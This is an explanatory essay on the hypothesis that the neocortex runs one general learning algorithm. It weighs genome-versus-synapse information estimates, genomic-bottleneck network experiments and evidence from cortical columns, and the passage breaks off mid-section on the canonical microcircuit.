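# Is the Brain Simpler Than It Looks? The Argument for a Single Learning Algorithm in the Cortex

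## The argument, and the brain anatomy it relies on

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and contains tens of billions of neurons, the cells that carry and process signals. Each neuron connects to many others, often thousands. A common intuition is that something with so many parts and connections must be extremely hard to design, and that building a machine with comparable abilities would be about as hard.

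A contrary argument has circulated in neuroscience, and later in artificial intelligence research, for about a century. Its defenders accept the numbers but deny that they measure how hard the brain is to design. They argue that most of the detail in an adult brain came from learning or from copying one pattern many times. Their main example is the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the outer surface of the mammalian brain ("the cortex" for short). They hold that one general-purpose learning algorithm runs in every part of it, learning to see at the back of the head and to plan at the front. If they are right, a designer would need to find that algorithm rather than solve sight, hearing, speech and planning one at a time.

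The number of parts in a computer chip doesn't determine how much design it needs. A memory chip may hold billions of transistors, yet engineers design one small storage cell and copy it across the chip. A processor with the same number of transistors takes far more work to design, because many more of its circuits differ from one another. Whether the cortex is more like the memory chip or the processor is an empirical question, and the evidence people cite comes mainly from recovery after brain damage, the adaptability of young brains, and circuits that look alike across the cortex.

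### The parts that matter here

A neuron takes in signals through branching fibres, its dendrites, and sends signals out along a single longer fibre, its axon. A synapse is the junction between two neurons, where activity in one makes the other more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and most neuroscientists think the brain stores much of what it learns in those changes. Plasticity is any change in neurons or their connections that results from activity, experience or injury.

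The cortex is two to four millimetres thick. Anatomists divide it into six layers, numbered from the surface inwards, according to the cells in each layer and their connections. Layer IV receives most of the signals from outside the cortex. Cells in layers II and III send their axons mainly to other parts of the cortex, and many cells in layers V and VI send theirs to structures below it. Most signals entering the cortex pass through the thalamus, a paired structure near the centre of the brain. One part of the thalamus relays signals from the eyes and another relays signals from the ears, each to its own area of cortex.

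Such a patch is called a cortical area, a region with its own typical inputs, outputs and function. Primary visual cortex (V1) receives signals relayed from the eyes, and primary auditory cortex (A1) receives signals relayed from the ears. The German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann drew the best-known map of the areas in 1909, based on the types and density of cells he saw under the microscope, and neuroscientists still use his numbering of them. Some areas have an undisputed link to a function. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) gives the example of Brodmann's area 4, which the cortex must act through to produce any voluntary movement.

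During a stage of early life called a critical period, experience shapes a brain circuit more strongly than it can later. A child born with a dense cataract may never see well through that eye if the cataract isn't removed for several years, whereas an adult who develops one usually sees well again after surgery. The rest of the eye may be healthy in both patients, but the child's visual cortex missed the chance to learn from clear images during the critical period.

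### How many neurons, and where

The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the whole brain comes from a 2009 study of four men who had died between the ages of 50 and 71. The researchers broke the tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that belonged to neurons and counted them in samples. The four brains had a mean of 86.1 billion neurons and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. From these figures, Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated a 95% confidence interval for the population mean of about 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and found a mean of 67.3 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals meet only at about 73 billion, and Goriely found that age, sex and brain weight did not clearly explain the difference.

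Roberto Lent, whose laboratory studied the five women and who helped invent the counting technique, has since defended the higher number. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), he answers the complaint about small samples by stressing how difficult it is to study post-mortem human brains, though he too recommends using the estimates with caution. The dispute changes little for the argument about design, because a brain with 65 billion neurons looks just as daunting as one with 95 billion.

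The distribution of the neurons matters more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) collects four counts of neurons in the cerebral cortex, which consists of the neocortex and a much smaller amount of evolutionarily older tissue. The counts average 10.2, 16.3, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and healthy individuals within a single study differ by a factor of about two. The lowest average comes from 43 brains and the highest from 94, so small samples do not explain the spread, but differences in method may. The cortex holds less than a fifth of the brain's neurons, according to the most quoted of these figures.

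Most of the remaining neurons are in the cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the brain, best known for helping to co-ordinate movement. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) put 16.3 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cortex and 0.7 billion outside both the cortex and cerebellum, which leaves about 69 billion for the cerebellum by subtraction. *Small but Mighty* (2024), a review of misconceptions about the cerebellum, gives a more cautious "over 50 billion". The cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's weight, according to *A journey through the anatomy of the cerebellum* (2025).

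Most of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, so the total is a weak measure of how hard a mind is to design. For example, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum and about 6 billion were in the rest of the brain.

Synapses are harder to count than neurons, and most totals are calculated from averages. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) describes the usual method, which multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because every synapse belongs to two neurons. Whether authors halve it depends on whether "synapses per neuron" covers both incoming and outgoing connections, and that alone can change the answer by a factor of two. Common estimates for the human brain lie between 100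 and 150 trillion, or roughly 10<sup>14</sup>, and a complete wiring list would need an entry for each synapse.

### The finished brain and the recipe for it

An adult brain develops from a fertilised egg, which has no neurons, only a genome and the cellular machinery to use it. Growth, pruning and learning produce the adult organ over some twenty years. The intuition about difficulty leaves out this process and treats the adult brain as the thing that somebody would have to design. The detail in an adult's connections comes partly from genes, partly from experience and partly from chance in growth. A Korean infant adopted by a French family, for example, grows up with circuits that handle French, and even identical twins do not have identical wiring because chance affects how each brain grows.

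Description length makes this distinction exact. It is the number of bits needed to specify a thing, and a long object can have a short description. A file of the first billion decimal digits of π takes up hundreds of megabytes, but a program of a few lines can print it. A record of a billion coin tosses takes up less space, but no short program can reproduce it. A complete list of an adult's synapses might also be very long and have no short description, because it reflects a particular life. The recipe that grew the brain could still be short, because it doesn't have to include French, the faces of that person's relatives, or anything else the growing brain learns.

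This moves the question from the size of the brain to the size and character of the recipe. It also leaves out much of what learning depends on. A learner with a short recipe needs experience to learn from, and a child gets years of it, with a body to act through and adults who correct mistakes.

### Three steps

The full argument contains three separate claims, and people who debate it often slide from one to the next.

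The *short-description claim* is that the instructions for building a brain are far shorter than a description of the adult brain's connections. One can test it by comparing the amount of information in the genome with the number of synapses.

The *common-algorithm claim*, which neuroscientists also call cortical uniformity, is that all areas of the neocortex run the same general-purpose learning algorithm.

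The *design inference* is that, given these two claims, building a comparable mind is easier than the brain's size suggests. This conclusion is only comparative, since the task could be much easier than making 10<sup>14</sup> separate decisions and still be too hard for any engineer.

The short-description claim can be true while the common-algorithm claim is false. The genome that builds the brain also builds the liver, the kidney and the eye, and its modest length does not imply that these organs do the same job. A short description could likewise specify a dozen different learning procedures for a dozen kinds of cortex, and the cortex could still look uniform from outside. Stem cells start out alike and turn into different tissues according to the signals around them. Patches of cortex might also start out alike, each carrying several built-in programs, with visual input switching on a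 program for vision and auditory input switching on another for hearing. An experimenter who sent visual signals to a patch that normally handles hearing would see it become visual, and could easily mistake the built-in vision program for a general learning algorithm.

The common-algorithm claim doesn't establish the design inference either. Even if the algorithm took only 1,000 bits to write down, there would be 2<sup>1,000</sup> strings of that length, about 10<sup>301</sup>, and knowing that the algorithm is short doesn't tell us where among them to look. The cortex also depends on the thalamus for input and on deeper structures for much of what makes an animal want one thing and avoid another, and those structures may contain a lot of specific design. Finally, the algorithm might be easy to state but take an impractical amount of computation to run.

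The conclusion could be true even if the claims supporting it are false. Engineers might build a comparable mind using methods that aren't based on the cortex, just as they built aircraft that don't flap their wings. Evidence against cortical uniformity would therefore remove one reason to expect the task to be manageable, but it wouldn't show that the task is unmanageable.

### From Lashley to Sutskever

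The American psychologist Karl Lashley gave the idea its first experimental support. In experiments he summarised in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he trained rats to run mazes, destroyed different amounts of cortex in different places and retested them. Their performance fell roughly in proportion to the amount of cortex they had lost, and the location of the damage made little difference. Lashley concluded that, for this kind of learning, one part of the cortex could do the work of another. But the maze was a poor test of this, because a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own movements. A rat that has lost one specialised area can still use others, and a larger injury destroys more of them. Lashley's results are therefore what one would expect on this task from either a uniform or a specialised cortex.

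Alan Turing reached a similar picture without using anatomy. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped there was so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and he guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Turing was already inferring that a simple brain mechanism would allow a simple learning program, although he only hoped that the mechanism was simple. Not everyone in artificial intelligence shared that hope. Marvin Minsky, for example, came to think of the mind as a large collection of different mechanisms with no single principle behind them.

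The anatomical premise comes from the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in 1978 that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer known for handheld computers, popularized the idea in *On Intelligence* (2004) and added a guess about what the operation might be. He suggested that each region stores the sequences of patterns it receives, predicts what will come next and passes a summary up to a higher region, which does the same over larger objects and longer stretches of time. In his account, genes determine which regions connect to which, so even this enthusiastic version of the argument requires information about wiring that the algorithm does not supply.

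Dean and colleagues, then at Google, defended, with qualifications, a "Single Algorithm Hypothesis" that one fundamental algorithm underlies "all or most cortical computations" and runs in many copies on different inputs. Alongside it, they defended a second hypothesis that the mind is modular. Both can be true, although people often treat specialised areas as a refutation of the common algorithm. Areas that run the same algorithm on different inputs will end up with different contents and functions, much as copies of one learning program do when one receives photographs and another receives speech.

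Jacob Cannell, a writer on artificial intelligence, made the boldest modern version of the argument in 2015. He disputed the view, associated with the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that evolution equipped the mind with many specialised mechanisms. Cannell argued that a genome can list the individual connections of a nervous system with a thousand neurons or fewer, but that for a large brain it can specify only modules and the links between them. If so, the size of a module would not indicate how much innate design it contains. He concluded that artificial minds comparable to human ones could arrive around the time researchers could train artificial neural networks with the computing power of a brain.

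Critics replied that the areas sit in nearly the same places in everyone, and that damage to particular areas can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces, for example. Defenders of the common algorithm can explain the shared locations, because the nerves from the eyes and ears also arrive in nearly the same places in everyone. Permanent loss is harder to explain. If any patch of cortex can learn any task, a neighbouring patch should eventually take over, but often it does so badly or not at all. Defenders have to add that the neighbouring patch is already used for something else, has passed its critical period, or lacks the necessary connections. Each of these explanations is plausible, but each makes the cortex somewhat less general in practice.

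Alex Zhu, who reviewed the question in 2020, took seriously the possibility that different inputs merely trigger different built-in programs. He moved towards the idea of a common algorithm because of the success of deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. This one general method had produced systems that classified images, synthesised speech and played the board game Go at or above human level. These results show that general learning procedures can perform well on very different tasks, but, as Zhu acknowledged, they are relevant to the cortex only to the extent that it learns in a similar way.

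Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, returned to the idea in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever called the cortex uniform and said it is divided into regions because neurons communicate mostly with their neighbours, so neurons that deal with speech have to sit together. He wondered how evolution could have given people a desire for something as abstract as social standing, which no sense organ detects. He suggested that the genome might specify a fixed location in the cortex and make activity there desirable. He then rejected this because, he said, children who lose half of their brain keep all their regions, which move to the remaining hemisphere. That somewhat overstates the clinical results, since such patients usually have some lasting loss of vision and movement on one side. Although he accepts a uniform cortex,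 Sutskever does not think the design problem is nearly solved. In the same conversation he predicted that current methods in artificial intelligence would "go some distance and then peter out", and he said that nobody yet knew how to build the kind of learner he had in mind.

### Strong and weak versions

These writers mean different things by a common algorithm. In the strong version, every area of the cortex performs the same computation, and areas differ only in what they connect to. If so, a patch of auditory cortex that received visual signals from birth, through connections equivalent to V1's, should become as good at vision as V1, and any shortfall would have to come from differences in the connections.

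In the weak version, all areas share a learning rule but apply it with local settings. One area might have more cells in layer IV than another, hold a signal for longer before it fades, or stay highly plastic for more years of childhood. Sending input to the wrong area would then partly succeed. Visual input sent to the auditory cortex, for example, might produce recognisable vision with traces of a circuit that evolution had tuned for sound.

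Dean and colleagues discuss weakening the claim in a different way, by restricting its scope. They draw on work by Andrew Saxe and others, who proposed that a qualitatively similar learning algorithm acts throughout the *primary sensory* cortices, the cortical areas where signals from the senses first arrive. The experiments that redirect an animal's senses provide direct evidence about those areas. Dean's group points out that language and planning actions in a hierarchy of goals seem to require more sophisticated inference than the algorithms Saxe's group examined. They leave open the possibility that the primary areas also have the machinery for this inference but use it less visibly.

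The design inference is more useful on some versions than on others. On the strong version, a designer has to find one computation and a plan of connections. The weak version adds a list of settings, which may be hard to find even if the list is short. Brodmann's numbering runs to 52 areas, and ten settings for each would make 520 numbers, far fewer than the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. But evolution had a very long time to adjust those numbers against one another, and if the system learns well only when most of them are nearly right, finding them could be most of the work. The version restricted to the senses helps the designer least, because it offers a way to learn to see and hear but doesn't cover the areas used for planning, reasoning and speech.

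## How much information the genome holds compared with the brain's connections

The short-description claim rests on comparing the amount of information in a human genome with the amount needed to list an adult brain's connections. Both amounts take only a few lines to calculate.

### Counting both sides

DNA is a chain of base pairs, and each pair can take one of four forms, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Picking one possibility out of four takes two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, so:

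3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

Most cells carry two copies of the genome, but the copies are so alike that the second adds little information. Some estimates of the genome's size are larger. In an interview with Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, Patel put it at 3 gigabytes, which corresponds to a full byte for each base pair.

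Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, estimated the other side in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He took 100 trillion connections and allowed ten floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store decimals) to describe each one. At the common size of 64 bits per number, that comes to:

100 trillion × 10 × 64 bits = 64 quadrillion bits

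Nielsen gives the total as about 70 quadrillion. Dividing by the genome's 6 billion bits gives a ratio of roughly 12 million.

Ten numbers per connection is a generous allowance. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, counted only the bits needed to identify the neuron at the far end of each synapse. Identifying one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes log<sub>2</sub>10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits, so 10<sup>14</sup> synapses take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, slightly less than the "six orders of magnitude" Zador claims. Even one bit per synapse, which is far too little to identify a neuron, would need 17,000 genomes. The ratio depends heavily on how one describes a connection, but the genome is much too small to hold the full list under any reasonable description.

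In an animal with few neurons, the genome can be large enough to list every connection. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection between them would take 302<sup>2</sup> bits, or about 91,000. Its genome of some 100 million base pairs could hold that table 2,000 times over, and the wiring is in fact largely the same from one worm to the next. The human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons. At some point between the two, a genome can no longer list every connection and has to encode rules for growing them.

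The 750 megabytes is also only an upper limit. As Zador points out, the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, though its brain presumably doesn't need 40 times as many instructions. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection has preserved roughly a tenth of the human sequence, which would leave about 75 megabytes to specify the whole body.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

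Nielsen's own headline ratio is much bigger than 12 million, because he doesn't divide by the whole genome. He starts from the roughly 125 million base pairs at which human and chimpanzee DNA differ, and assumes "for the sake of argument" that half of the difference concerns the brain:

125 million × 2 bits = 250 million bits

250 million ÷ 2 = 125 million bits for the brain

70 quadrillion ÷ 125 million ≈ 560 million

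He rounds this to half a billion. He also converts the 125 million bits to English text at about one bit per letter and gets 25 million words, about 30 times the length of the King James Bible.

The ratio grew because the divisor is 48 times smaller, while the number on top is unchanged. The two numbers are now mismatched. The 70 quadrillion bits describe every connection in a human brain, including those a chimpanzee's brain has in some form, but the 125 million bits describe only the differences between the two genomes. They are like a 16-megabyte update to a program of several gigabytes, and the size of the update doesn't measure the size of the program. Even as a measure of the differences, the figure is too low, because a usable list would also have to record where in the genome each one falls.

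Nielsen acknowledges part of this problem, granting that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what they share with humans. But he guesses that it doesn't, and that the most interesting principles of human thought are in the 125 million bits. Marblestone leans the other way in his conversation with Patel. He thinks a mouse's cortex has a lot in common with a human's, and that a fairly small number of genetic changes could have enlarged it and adjusted what it learns from. On that view, the chimpanzee comparison measures a late adjustment to a very old design. The whole-genome ratio of 12 million is the better one to quote because it doesn't depend on who is right.

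### A million lines of code

At the Singularity Summit in 2010, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the same arithmetic to make a forecast about software. He started with 800 million bytes for the genome, reduced them to 50 million by removing redundancy, assigned half to the brain, and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. Press coverage of the talk prompted the biologist PZ Myers to write *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, in which he describes and criticizes the calculation.

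The second step is weaker than it looks. Kurzweil described it as lossless compression, which shortens a file without discarding anything, but the best DNA compressors shrink human sequences by only about a fifth. His 50 million bytes are easier to defend as a guess at how much of the genome is functional, since comparisons with other mammals suggest a similar figure, 75 megabytes. Kurzweil, like Nielsen, is guessing when he assigns half of the information to the brain.

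Myers's deeper objection was that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design at all. In his account, it contains molecular tools and conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain takes shape through interactions among billions of cells, though biologists don't yet understand most of those interactions. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote, and the program is development. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's code. Understanding what RHEB does requires knowing how it acts on several other proteins in a pathway that controls cell growth. Biologists learned this by experiment and could not have worked it out from the sequence.

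Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He said he had claimed only that the information in the genome limits the information in the brain before the brain interacts with its environment. Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), replied that the information in the seed that starts a process puts no upper bound on the result when later interactions keep adding information. He said nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that Microsoft Word must be simple.

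Whether this defeats the bound depends on where the added information comes from. In terms of description length, the accounting looks like this:

adult brain ≤ genome + egg cell and laws of chemistry + input from outside + chance events in growth

Interactions between cells shape much of the result, but they have no separate term because they follow from the things already on the list. Similarly, a short program that prints the digits of π may carry out billions of steps, each depending on the ones before, without getting any longer. Myers is right that a small seed can produce an intricate result, but wrong that the interactions themselves lift the limit on its description length.

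His processor example actually shows that outside input adds information. Microsoft's programmers wrote Word and somebody installed it, so the number of transistors could not have limited its size. A person's knowledge of French and of their relatives' faces also comes from outside, which is why Kurzweil restricted his claim to the brain before it meets its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), objected that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella thought Myers was too harsh but agreed more with him than with Kurzweil.

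His objection means that a brain's design can't be cleanly separated from its contents, but it doesn't add to the instructions a child inherits. Light, gravity and speech are already present in every infant's surroundings, and anyone building a learning machine has to supply something like them but doesn't have to invent them. The bound therefore holds for what a child inherits, if the egg cell is counted too, but doesn't apply to what an adult knows.

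Kurzweil also said that the cerebellum repeats one small module about ten billion times and that the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times. Myers replied that neurons of the same type are as different as snowflakes, and that the differences matter and "are not specified in the genome." But if the genome doesn't specify them, they must come from experience or chance, which is the short-description claim. Novella's objection is harder to answer. He argues that each copy of a module has its own meaningful pattern of links to other regions and to the body, and that these patterns may be simple in the primary visual cortex, where neurons form an orderly map of the visual field, but not in the areas used for abstract thought.

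Myers's reply is strongest against the last step of the conversion, from bytes of DNA to lines of code. A line of code can be short because it calls on a library someone else wrote, and DNA relies on chemistry in the same way. A gene can specify a protein in a few hundred letters because physics folds the chain into shape without instructions from the genome, which is help a programmer doesn't have. In 2010 Myers could still call predicting a protein's shape from its sequence an unsolved problem. Programs such as AlphaFold have since made it routine for many proteins, but the shape alone doesn't reveal everything a protein does in a living cell. However, much of the genome serves to keep cells alive, by getting energy and clearing waste, and software doesn't need those functions. A program that did what a newborn's brain does might be shorter than 25 megabytes or much longer, and we can't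 determine which from the genome.

### The genomic bottleneck

Zador coined the term "genomic bottleneck" for the mismatch between genome and wiring. Each generation inherits what evolution has discovered about wiring a brain through the genome, which is too small to list every connection and can only encode rules for making them. A rule can be as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours," which wires a grid of any size. Other rules depend on molecules on cell surfaces, so that an axon carrying one marker forms synapses with cells carrying another.

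He argued that the genome's wiring rules must already build in a great deal of useful structure, because many animals function well soon after birth. He rejected the idea that the brain is a blank slate with an all-purpose learner. He also suggested that the genome's limited capacity might be an advantage, because if it can't store every detail of one solution, it has to store something more general, which may also work in new situations.

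In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador tested the idea on artificial neural networks, in which the connections are numbers called weights. Engineers normally start with random weights, which training then adjusts. The researchers instead generated the starting weights with a much smaller network, which stood in for the genome. They gave each neuron in the large network a binary label, a loose counterpart to surface markers. The small network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produced all the starting weights for the large network.

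To find a good genome network, the researchers trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to the resulting weights, used its output as the large network's new starting point, and repeated the cycle 500 times. They then measured how well the large network did before any training of its own. The results for two standard image tasks, in both of which random guessing scores 10%, were:

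| Task | Weights and other parameters in the full network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training, without compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

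At 322-fold compression, the genome network had 1,973 parameters. When the researchers shuffled the weights it had generated, the score on digits fell to chance, so the score depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their general range. On the video game BeamRider, the large network still played almost perfectly from the start at about 3,500-fold compression. On a simulated running animal, whose control network had only about 6,000 parameters, they reported near-full performance at 4.9-fold compression.

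The compressed networks began at a higher score than a network with random starting weights, but then improved along the same curve, so they did not learn faster. Transfer to new tasks was mixed. A genome network fitted to digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing images. One fitted to the colour photographs helped with photographs of house numbers as much as copying all the weights did, although it passed on 92 times fewer values.

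These experiments make it much more plausible that a small set of instructions can produce a large, competent network. They achieved far less compression than the brain requires, which is 400,000-fold according to a statement reprinted by SciTechDaily. Shuvaev and colleagues have a reason to expect higher ratios in larger networks. Labels need only about log<sub>2</sub>*N* digits to distinguish *N* neurons, so the smallest possible genome network grows very slowly as the large network grows. But that is the minimum for telling neurons apart, and a network that does something difficult may need a much larger genome network. The researchers also call their procedure biologically unrealistic, because it writes what the large network has learned back into its genome, which animals can't do. Finally, each genome network encoded the solution to a particular task, not a general ability to learn.

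Others have since tried different encodings. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes one from 2023 that gives each neuron a profile over a few "genes" and computes every connection weight from a small table of how the genes interact. For 1,000 neurons and 10 genes, this takes about 20,000 numbers instead of a million. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact developmental program had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones, though the comparison included only 65 competent random networks and the two groups' weights came from different distributions.

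*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up most relevant to the cortex, combines a compact genome with repeated modules. The team built a chain of identical modules of 20 to 80 artificial neurons. One task was to report whether the last *n* digits of a binary stream contained an odd or even number of ones, for every *n* up to 40. The connections inside a module could be copied to the next, but earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that copying the links *between* modules failed. This is a small-scale example of Novella's objection, since the copies were useful only if each had its own links to its neighbours. Hamidi's team then trained a small network to generate those links. This method solved equally hard versions of the task with far fewer trained numbers than setting each link separately,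 and it needed hardly any more as the chain grew longer. So links that differ from copy to copy can still have a short description, at least in a test of working memory that is very simple by the standards of a brain.

### Short recipes that are hard to find

The arithmetic and the experiments are good evidence that the brain has a short description. The inference about its design needs more evidence, because a description several megabytes long may be neither simple nor easy to discover.

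Nielsen's 125 million bits are about 16 megabytes and Kurzweil's estimate is 25, so both are about the size of a large piece of software. Nielsen finds this encouraging because a group of people might together understand something that size. But he doesn't believe anyone will ever find a really short program for intelligence, meaning one of up to about a thousand lines. He still recommends that researchers act as though one exists, because he thinks optimists try more things and so discover more, which may be good research advice but isn't evidence about the brain.

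At Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes a line, a thousand lines would take up 25 kilobytes, a thousandth of what he allots to the brain. We can't determine from the genome's size whether the true recipe lies near the top or the bottom of that range. Nor is its size evidence for a common algorithm over specialised ones. If a tenth of Kurzweil's million lines were for the cortex and were divided equally among Brodmann's 52 areas, each area would have its own program of nearly 2,000 lines. The genome would therefore have ample room for the many different mechanisms that make up the mind in Marvin Minsky's account.

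A recipe short enough to store can still be hard to find, because a vast number of other recipes have the same length. Similarly, Zador mentions the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. It fits on one line, but following it takes an enormous amount of computation.

A slightly better brain can help an animal survive, and later generations can build on it, so evolution didn't have to guess blindly. Even so, Zador describes the search as drawing on the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. The compression experiments also needed a longer search to find fewer numbers, though on a smaller scale. Shuvaev's team could train all 636,010 numbers in the full digit network, starting from random weights, in about 20 passes through the training images. Finding about 2,000 good numbers instead took 500 cycles,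 each using a sixth of the images, which adds up to about 83 passes, not counting the work of fitting the genome networks.

The length of evolution's search is a poor estimate of how long it will take to engineer intelligence, because engineers needn't repeat that search. Natural selection has no foresight and gets little information from each life beyond the number of offspring, whereas an engineer can calculate which way to adjust every weight in a network and can borrow from existing brains. The timing of evolution's stages may be more informative. Zador dates the first vertebrates to about 500 million years ago and the basic organisation of the neocortex to at least 100 million, while Nielsen puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lines at only 5 million. Zador infers that language and reasoning may be fairly easy to add once the older foundation is in place, and that a machine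 with a mouse's intelligence might be most of the way to one with ours. If he is right, most of the difficulty lies in the parts of the brain's design that humans share with other mammals, including the neocortex.

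## Repeated circuits in the cortex, and how far areas differ

The human genome is large enough to encode either one learning algorithm for the whole cortex or a different one for each area, so defenders of a single algorithm need evidence from the cortex itself. Much of the evidence they cite is anatomical. Different areas contain similar types of neurons, in similar layers, with similar connections, and defenders infer from this that the areas also work in similar ways.

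### Columns for touch and vision

Vernon Mountcastle came to this view through experiments on touch. In the 1950s he lowered fine electrodes into the somatosensory cortex of cats, which receives signals from the skin, muscles and joints. When an electrode came close to a neuron, he looked for the body part and the kind of stimulus that made the neuron fire. Some neurons responded when hairs were bent, and others to pressure on the skin, movement of a joint or stimulation of deeper tissue. *Parallel Processing of Cutaneous Information in the Somatosensory System of the Cat* (Dykes, 1982) reports that Mountcastle's 1957 study covered 685 neurons.

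When Mountcastle pushed an electrode into the somatosensory cortex at right angles to the surface, all the neurons along its track responded to the same kind of stimulus, applied to overlapping parts of the body. On a slanted track, the kind of stimulus that neurons responded to changed abruptly, for example from touch on the skin to pressure on the tissue beneath it. He concluded that the somatosensory cortex is made up of vertical columns, each serving one point on the body and one class of sense receptor.

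Dykes describes how later researchers, recording at much closer intervals, found several complete maps of the body where their predecessors had drawn one. Each map responded mainly to a single class of receptor. In cats, area 3a responded to stimulation of deep tissue and the neighbouring area 3b responded to touch on the skin. When an electrode crossed from 3a into 3b, the responses changed suddenly, and it found no more neurons driven by deep tissue while it remained in 3b. Some of the sudden changes that Mountcastle took for borders between columns may therefore have been borders between maps.

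In an essay published in *The Mindful Brain* (1978), Mountcastle extended his idea from touch to the entire cortex. He proposed that the local circuit performs the same basic operation everywhere and that areas do different jobs because they have different connections. On this view, the motor cortex controls movement because of where its signals go, not because its circuitry is specially suited to movement. His basic unit was the minicolumn, a vertical cord of about 110 neurons, roughly 0.03 millimetres across. A few hundred minicolumns made up a larger column, half a millimetre to a millimetre wide. If he was right, anyone who worked out the operation in one small piece of cortex would understand the rest as well.

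Mountcastle's claim was narrower than the one people often attribute to him. The Information Philosopher's web page *Vernon Mountcastle* notes that he wrote of columns having a similar "processing" function, which Jeff Hawkins later called a common algorithm. It also quotes his remark that the idea had nothing to do with Karl Lashley's view that one part of the cortex can substitute for another. Two areas could process signals in the same way and still learn by different rules, so Mountcastle's proposal, even if correct, would not establish a common *learning* algorithm.

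David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found columns in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats and monkeys. Most neurons in V1 respond best to an edge or bar at a particular angle. When Hubel and Wiesel pushed an electrode straight down from the surface of the cortex, the neurons it passed preferred nearly the same angle. When they moved the electrode sideways, the preferred angle shifted, sometimes in apparent jumps of about 10 degrees every 25 to 50 micrometres. At that rate, the full 180 degrees spans roughly half a millimetre to a millimetre of cortex.

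Neurons in V1 also tend to respond more strongly to one eye than to the other, and those that respond more to the same eye lie together in ocular dominance columns. Hubel and Wiesel estimated that in the cat, ocular dominance columns are 0.5 millimetres wide and orientation columns 0.1 millimetres wide (cited in da Costa and Martin, 2010). Hubel and Wiesel pictured V1 as many copies of a larger block, the hypercolumn, which contained every orientation for both eyes. Dean and colleagues estimated that a hypercolumn contains about 60,000 neurons.

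Researchers later reported columns in cortical areas other than those for touch and vision. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* lists examples from the motor cortex and from association areas, which combine information from several senses. It also describes patchy inputs to the auditory cortex of the echidna. In the somatosensory cortex of the platypus, regions that respond only to touch on the bill are separate from regions that respond to both touch and electric fields. The ancestors of these egg-laying mammals split from ours more than 160 million years ago, so some tendency to group similar neurons is either very old or easy to evolve.

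### The canonical microcircuit

A column is a group of neurons that respond alike, but an algorithm depends on how neurons act on one another. In 1989, Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge proposed a wiring pattern for these interactions, which they called a canonical microcircuit. They had recorded from inside single neurons in the cat's visual cortex while sending a brief electrical pulse along the fibres that lead to it from the thalamus. The neurons were briefly excited, then inhibited for much longer. A model with only three groups of neurons could reproduce this response. The groups represented the excitatory neurons of the upper layers, those of the deep layers, and the inhibitory neurons that act on both.

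Douglas and Martin later filled in the layers. In their account, combined with what anatomists know about the connections between areas, a signal travels roughly as follows:

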